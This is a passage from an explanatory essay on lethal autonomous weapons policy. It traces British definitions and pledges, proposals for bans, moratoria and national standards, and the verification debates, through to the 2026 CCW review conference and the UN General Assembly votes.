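British ministers went further in Parliament. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control, a much stronger commitment than saying that it currently was. He acknowledged that the Royal Navy had defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, that could fire automatically, but said that a human operator oversaw the whole engagement. His idea of control therefore included a person on the loop, who might have only seconds to intervene.

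On 17 June Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that Britain had no plans to develop lethal autonomous robots. He declined to make this a formal national moratorium, and the government did not support an international ban because it considered existing law sufficient. A later government could therefore reverse the policy without repealing a law or withdrawing from a treaty. Having to explain the change to Parliament would have been an uncertain political limit.

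Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan set a stricter and clearer limit than these general statements on autonomy. They required a person to identify the target. The RAF's original Brimstone missile could use its own radar to search for armoured vehicles after launch, so the ministry bought a version that could also follow a laser that a crew member aimed at the target.

### Did the British definition empty the pledge?

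Critics argued that Britain's pledge not to build autonomous weapons ruled out very little, because its definition of autonomy required something close to human understanding. The pledge would exclude only machines nobody knew how to build. It would allow the aircraft that hunts lorries in a valley, which would need senior review in the United States, as long as the aircraft only followed programmed rules.

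The criticism applies much more strongly to the ministry's 2017 doctrine than to two earlier British statements. The sentence in the 2011 note referred to human intervention and did not use the word "autonomous", so on its natural reading it covered the aircraft in the valley, as did Lord Astor's promise of human control. The 2017 doctrine largely kept the old definition, under which no country had "fully autonomous" weapons, and stated that Britain had none and had no intention of developing them.

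In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence found that the British definition differed from those of most other governments. It thought this made it harder for Britain to take a useful part in international discussions, and recommended a definition closer to other countries'. The government replied that the ministry had no plans to change its definition and would instead seek agreement in the United Nations talks.

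There is a reasonable argument for setting a high bar for calling a machine autonomous. If every machine that follows rules is only automated, the people who wrote the rules or sent it out, rather than the machine, stay responsible for what it does. But a promise about autonomy is of little use to voters if they and the ministry mean different things by the word. The ministry could have kept the principle that people are responsible and still told the public which weapons it would refuse to build.

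The ministry published a fuller policy in June 2022, eleven years after its note had called for one quickly. In *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement could mean supervising the weapon at the time of the attack or setting the limits within which it operates.

The new position is clearer than the old one because it applies to weapons that can be built. It is also more permissive than the natural reading of the 2011 sentence. A commander who limited the aircraft to attacking lorries carrying rockets, in one valley and for ten minutes, might meet the new standard without seeing the lorry it attacked. The British standard now resembles the American one, using "context-appropriate" where the American one uses "appropriate".

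A second Lords committee asked the government in December 2023 to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon system. The government declined in 2024. It had stopped defending an unusual definition, but it still would not give Parliament a definition to check its promises against.

### Other states

Other countries with advanced programmes had published less. If Human Rights Watch was right that the American directive was the first public policy on fully autonomous weapons, Israel, France and China had none in November 2012. All three had practical reasons to consider one. Israel had built Harpy, which attacks radars without a person selecting them, and exported it to China and other buyers. France was about to fly nEUROn, its experimental combat aircraft, for the first time.

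All three commented on the subject at United Nations meetings during 2013, but in general terms, and none published rules comparable to the American directive. Their lack of detail is weak evidence of what they intended to build, since a state may say little because it has no plans, has not decided, or prefers to keep its plans secret.

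## What did critics and international bodies propose?

Between 2009 and 2013, some critics asked for a treaty banning weapons that choose their own targets. United Nations investigators and the Red Cross mostly asked governments to settle the hard questions before deploying such weapons. Several American lawyers thought the existing law of armed conflict was sufficient if each country wrote careful standards for applying it. Diplomats in Geneva have debated versions of all these ideas since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to keep working for two more years.

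### Prohibition

Sharkey and Sparrow founded ICRAC in 2009 with the philosopher Peter Asaro and Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies arms control. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* asked governments to discuss banning the development, deployment and use of "armed autonomous unmanned systems". It also asked them to consider limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated aircraft, and bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robotic space weapons. In an interview with the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Altmann said the group would develop concrete proposals and hoped some states would take the initiative.

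At a workshop ICRAC held in Berlin in September 2010, a majority of participants endorsed a statement that called for prohibiting autonomous weapons and restricting the number and capabilities of remotely operated ones. One of their reasons was that automated systems were speeding up warfare and undermining people's ability to make responsible decisions, according to ICRAC's *New York Times: War Machines* (2010). Untergrund-Blättle's *Expert Workshop on Limiting Armed Tele-Operated and Autonomous Systems* (2010) reprinted the statement with a warning that participants disagreed about its details, the ethics and the political strategy.

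*Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010) quotes the statement's central belief, that no machine should "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force. The majority also wanted at least one person to be responsible for every such decision. These demands are separate, because the British rule that the last person to give an order is responsible would meet the second even if a machine later picked the target.

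Asaro tried to give the ban a legal basis in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argued that killing someone is lawful only if it is not arbitrary, and that this requires a person who can weigh the evidence, interpret the rules and ask whether those rules fit the case. He compared this to a court, where people would not accept an automatic process in place of a judge. He concluded that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to kill to a machine, however accurate it is.

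The comparison with a court is not very convincing. A defendant gets an individual hearing, but the law of armed conflict lets an attacker kill an enemy soldier simply for belonging to the enemy's forces. Asaro could still argue that even a gunner who sees none of his victims chooses where to fire, but that choice requires much less human judgement than a trial does.

Human Rights Watch took up the demand for a ban in *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty and in their own laws. Its definition included weapons with a person on the loop if the supervision was too limited to matter. Otherwise, a government could avoid the ban by giving someone the power to stop an attack but too little time to use it.

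Besides its doubts about whether machines could obey the law and who would answer for them, the organisation worried about how governments might use them at home. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a dictator with robots would not need their consent. Such a refusal can matter a great deal, as it did in Egypt, where the army announced on 31 January 2011 that it would not use force against protesters and President Mubarak resigned 11 days later. A treaty would make such weapons harder for a dictator to buy if the main manufacturing countries joined it, even if he ignored it himself.

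Human Rights Watch wanted states to act before the weapons existed. Its precedent was the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which states adopted before any army had used them widely. But that ban covered a single device that armies could easily do without, whereas autonomy can be added to almost any weapon. The American armed forces were also planning much of their future around autonomy.

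The most serious objection to a permanent ban is that more civilians would die under it if Arkin was right that machines would eventually kill fewer of them than soldiers do. Supporters of a ban could reply that nobody had built such a machine and that states could amend a treaty if someone did, but people who object to machine killing as such could not consistently make that reply.

### Caution before deployment

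In an August 2010 report to the General Assembly, Philip Alston, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, recommended that the Secretary-General convene soldiers, officials, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to work out how robotic weapons could comply with the law. He wanted the group to consider testing before deployment, recordings that would let investigators reconstruct an attack, and safety standards at least as high as those for comparable manned systems. He did not ask for a ban, but he wanted the group to consider whether states should ever fully automate lethal force.

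In a speech at Sanremo in September 2011, Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), acknowledged that a robot might behave more carefully than a person on the battlefield. But he asked what would happen if nobody could program one to obey the law reliably, and said states should consider the legal, ethical and social questions before developing or deploying such weapons. That autumn, in a report on the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts, the ICRC called the programming task "monumental" and said it might be impossible.

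Asking governments to think first was reasonable in 2011, when nobody had good evidence about what the machines could eventually do. But the request set no standard for how much thought was enough, and it placed no limit on a government that considered the question and then went ahead.

In a spring 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, Alston's successor, asked every country to declare a moratorium on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. The moratorium would cover at least their testing, production, transfer, purchase and use, and would last until states agreed on an international framework. He also proposed a high-level panel to help draft the framework. That June, Britain declined to adopt a moratorium.

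A moratorium makes sense if stopping later would be much harder than stopping now. Companies that have built production lines will lobby to keep them, and commanders who rely on a weapon will resist giving it up. However, Heyns's version had two weaknesses. A state that opposed autonomous weapons could make the moratorium permanent by refusing to agree on a framework. Stopping tests would also make it harder to find out whether the weapons could comply with the law, one of the questions Heyns wanted answered. Engineers could reduce this second problem by testing the recognition software on unarmed aircraft.

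### National standards under existing law

Anderson and Waxman argued against both a treaty and official silence. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. An aircraft might first choose its route, then point out possible targets, then recommend an attack, and finally attack unless someone objected. They saw no obvious point in this sequence where a treaty could set a limit. They also doubted that the countries most likely to misuse autonomous weapons would obey a treaty.

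They proposed instead that the United States develop strict internal standards, based on existing law, for designing, testing and using autonomous weapons. It would publish as much as it could and persuade its allies to adopt similar standards, which might gradually become an international norm. They wanted the government to move quickly, before campaigners or less scrupulous armies set the world's expectations.

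Schmitt accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons law with targeting law. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a military target, or if it by nature causes unnecessary suffering. An autonomous aircraft that cannot recognise civilians may still be lawful over a desert or the open sea, where there are no civilians. Existing law already forbids using the same aircraft in a town.

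This argument is a good answer to the claim that all autonomous weapons would break the law, but a weaker reason not to ban them, because states may ban a lawful weapon if they expect soldiers to misuse it. Most anti-personnel landmines could be used lawfully with proper markings and maps, yet most states have banned them.

A treaty could limit autonomy even if it increases in small steps, just as the law sets an alcohol limit for drivers even though alcohol affects them gradually. The treaty could draw the line where software begins to attack targets that no person has selected, even if some weapons would fall very near that line.

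The main problem with national standards is that each government judges its own compliance. In 2012 only a small minority of states were known to review new weapons systematically, although Additional Protocol I requires its parties to do so. The American directive on autonomous weapons, issued that November, was close to what Anderson and Waxman had in mind, except that outsiders learned little about its reviews. In 2023 the United States also launched a political declaration on the military use of artificial intelligence, which is not legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not.

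### Is a war without risk easier to start?

Some arguments for restraint were political. In paragraphs 517 to 519 of its 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence observed that the danger to a country's own forces had helped restrain aggressive policy. If unmanned aircraft removed that danger, leaders might go to war when they would otherwise have negotiated. The ministry thought this question needed an answer before the aircraft became ubiquitous, and feared it might already be too late.

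The ministry also worried about legitimacy, because an insurgent whose enemy fights from another continent can present himself as the underdog and the West as a "cowardly bully". It reported a view that killing in war is moral, not just legal, only if the person who kills accepts some risk or sacrifice.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued almost the reverse in *Moral Predators* (2010). He held that someone who orders another person to achieve a good aim should not expose that person to a lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the aim. The principle has exceptions, for instance if the safer method is unjust. By this principle, a commander who can send a robot to defuse a bomb should not send a technician. Likewise, if a military action is just and a remotely flown aircraft can carry it out as well as a manned one, the commander has a duty to use the remote aircraft.

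Strawser's principle is hard to reject for a single mission, because few people would defend risking a pilot's life to make the country think harder about its next war. Anderson and Waxman also objected to such reasoning because it uses soldiers' lives to put pressure on politicians. The same reasoning would count against body armour and field hospitals.

But the worry is about policy over many years, so a duty to protect crews on one mission does not remove it. Strawser's principle assumes that the action is just. If force that is cheap and poses no risk to crews leads governments to take more unjust actions, commanders can fulfil their duty on every mission while their country acts unjustly more often. The sensible remedy is probably to make governments justify their wars in other ways, such as a vote in the legislature, rather than to put pilots back in danger.

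In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American operations in Libya were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a president can keep forces in combat without Congress's approval. It argued this partly because no American ground troops were involved and American forces faced little danger. The case is evidence that low risk makes it easier to avoid a vote. Predators were attacking targets in Libya, but manned aircraft were flying there too, so the case is only weak evidence about drones in particular.

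Almost all of this concerns remote control, since a Reaper crew in Nevada is already safe. Strawser himself defended remotely flown aircraft but opposed weapons that decide by themselves to kill, and he denied that the first must lead to the second.

Autonomy could also increase the scale of drone warfare. The US Air Force needed about 27 pilots for each of its patrols, so ten more patrols over another country required some 270 pilots, along with many more analysts and mechanics. The shortage of trained people restrained war, though nobody had intended it to. A government with aircraft that needed few people could keep up small attacks in many places at once, and Heyns feared that this would lead to permanent low-level conflict. Autonomy would also remove the crew members who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

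### Arms races and hacking

Critics also feared that the weapons would spread. Steve Wright, a member of ICRAC, pointed out that arms fairs were full of unmanned aircraft and said it was "naive to think they will remain in the hands of governments" (ICRAC's *Guardian: Campaigners call for tighter controls of deadly drones* (2010)). The aircraft did spread, and Alwardt's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2021) described them as increasingly common throughout the world. Wright was warning about drones in general, but autonomy would make the problem worse, since a small armed group can copy software far more easily than it can train hundreds of pilots.

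Rival automated systems might also react to each other in ways neither side intended. A mild example occurred in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent before they recovered most of the loss, all in little more than half an hour. The exchanges later cancelled some of the worst trades, but two countries could not undo shots their aircraft had already fired at each other.

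The evidence of hacking available in 2011 mainly concerned data links. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that militants in Iraq had intercepted Predator video with software costing about $26. They could watch the video but could not steer the aircraft. An autonomous aircraft would send less over its link, leaving eavesdroppers less to intercept. But an enemy who altered the software before take-off could affect every aircraft using it, and there might be no crew watching who could notice the problem.

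### What exactly would each proposal forbid?

The proposals of 2009 to 2013 differed in how much they covered, and none of them contained a detailed plan for checking compliance.

| Proposal | What states could not do | Guns that shoot down missiles, such as Phalanx | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | Develop, deploy or use armed autonomous unmanned systems | No stated exemption | An arms control regime that states had yet to design |
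| *Losing Humanity* | Develop, produce or use fully autonomous weapons, including those with only nominal supervision | Treated as automatic forerunners, not as fully autonomous | The parties to a treaty, with national reviews from the start of development |
| Heyns | Test, make, trade or use lethal autonomous robots until they agreed on a framework | No clear exemption | Each government, with an appeal for openness |
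| Anderson, Waxman and Schmitt | Field weapons that are unlawful in themselves, or use any weapon unlawfully | No exemption needed | Each government's own lawyers and testers |

Alston, Kellenberger and the ICRC are not in the table because in 2010 and 2011 they did not propose to forbid anything new.

The missing exemptions mattered because a strict ban would have required navies to switch off guns that had protected ships for decades, and few would have agreed. But an exemption for "defensive" weapons could be too broad, because a country can call almost any weapon defensive. Exempting weapons by their targets is safer, for instance by allowing machines to fire at missiles and shells but not at vehicles with people inside.

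Verification is harder still. Inspectors enforcing a chemical weapons treaty can visit a factory and take samples, but two drones may look identical even if only one has software that waits for a crew member's approval. Inspectors could find the difference by reading the code, but few states would show them their most secret software, and an engineer could change it soon after they left. The UK Ministry of Defence expected the first breakthroughs in this kind of software to come from civilian companies, so inspecting military laboratories would not be enough.

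In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann suggested checking individual attacks instead of the weapons. A state would keep a secret file of what the operator saw and did before each attack. A computer would calculate a short code, called a hash, from the file, and the code would no longer match if anyone later altered the file. The state would promptly give the code to an international body. If an attack later looked suspicious, such as one that destroyed a farmer's lorry, inspectors could ask to see the file and check it against the code.

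This is a clever way around the problem of secrecy, because inspectors could tell whether someone had rewritten the record without the state having to reveal its tactics in advance. But a state could leave an attack out of its records and deny responsibility for it. Even a genuine record of someone pressing a button does not prove that the person had examined the target. And no inspection could stop a government from changing the software once a serious war began.

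A treaty could still be worth having without reliable verification. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies have largely obeyed it. States have less reason to cheat on that ban, though, because the military benefit of blinding lasers is small.

### The talks in Geneva

Campaigners took their case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including blinding lasers. Its members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and first met to do so in May 2014, when Arkin and Sharkey both spoke. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which was similar to the panel Alston had wanted but was run by diplomats.

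By 2019 the members had endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles do not forbid any weapon, and they are close to what Anderson, Waxman and Schmitt had argued.

The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. At its review conference in December 2021, most states wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing such negotiations. The conference agreed only to consider possible measures, with ten days of meetings in 2022. An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct won little support. At that time 40 countries had called for new law. One of them, China, wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, which would have let it keep developing them.

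### The General Assembly votes

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Its resolutions are not binding, but they show where governments stand. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. After voting for it, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists five votes against it, from Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia.

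The second resolution arranged talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on CCW members to finish drafting elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025). The fourth, in October 2026, urged states to negotiate rules, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

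| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support stayed almost level while the resolutions became more demanding, a modest success for the campaigners. But the opposition became more powerful when the United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, voted against the next two. In October 2026 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in voting no, while China abstained. In Excélsior's report, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes China's ambiguity as calculated, since China says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are right.

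### The 2026 review conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. The experts made progress towards one in early September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. This was an achievement given the disputes over definitions in 2011. The text also set out elements of a possible agreement but did not settle whether that agreement would be binding.

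The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

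About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on the Saturday, then agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

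Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such an agreement. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had agreed only to talk for a 14th year.

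Nakamitsu's view is defensible, since the experts now have to draft an instrument rather than only discuss the subject. But they still need consensus, and the mandate gives opponents no new reason to accept binding rules. The governments that wanted only national standards have so far kept their freedom and lost little through the talks.

Critics' demands have become narrower since 2012. The ICRC, which once asked only for caution, now wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Either proposal could allow a ship's gun that fires only at missiles, which removes one of the main practical objections to the early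 proposals for a ban.

The aircraft hunting lorries is a harder case because it targets vehicles, so a ban on targeting people might not cover it, even though its missile would kill the driver. Its legality would then depend on how predictable its effects were, or on what counts as meaningful control. A treaty that left those terms as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" would leave much of the decision to each government.

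Waiting has also made a ban harder to enforce. In 2012 campaigners hoped to prohibit weapons that did not yet exist. According to the Jamaica Gleaner, activists now say that armed drones able to strike independently have already seen limited use, though not widespread deployment. Outsiders often cannot confirm such claims because, according to Anews, public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a scheme to solve this verification problem, but no state has adopted it.

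Some observers want willing states to negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those states could then agree on strong rules without Russian or American consent. The main producers could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the mine ban, but even a CCW protocol adopted by consensus would bind only the states that accepted it.

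The mine treaty offers some support to both sides. It helped cut the trade in mines sharply, and for years even some countries outside it largely followed its rules. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure if its members believed an enemy's machines were about to outfight their soldiers.
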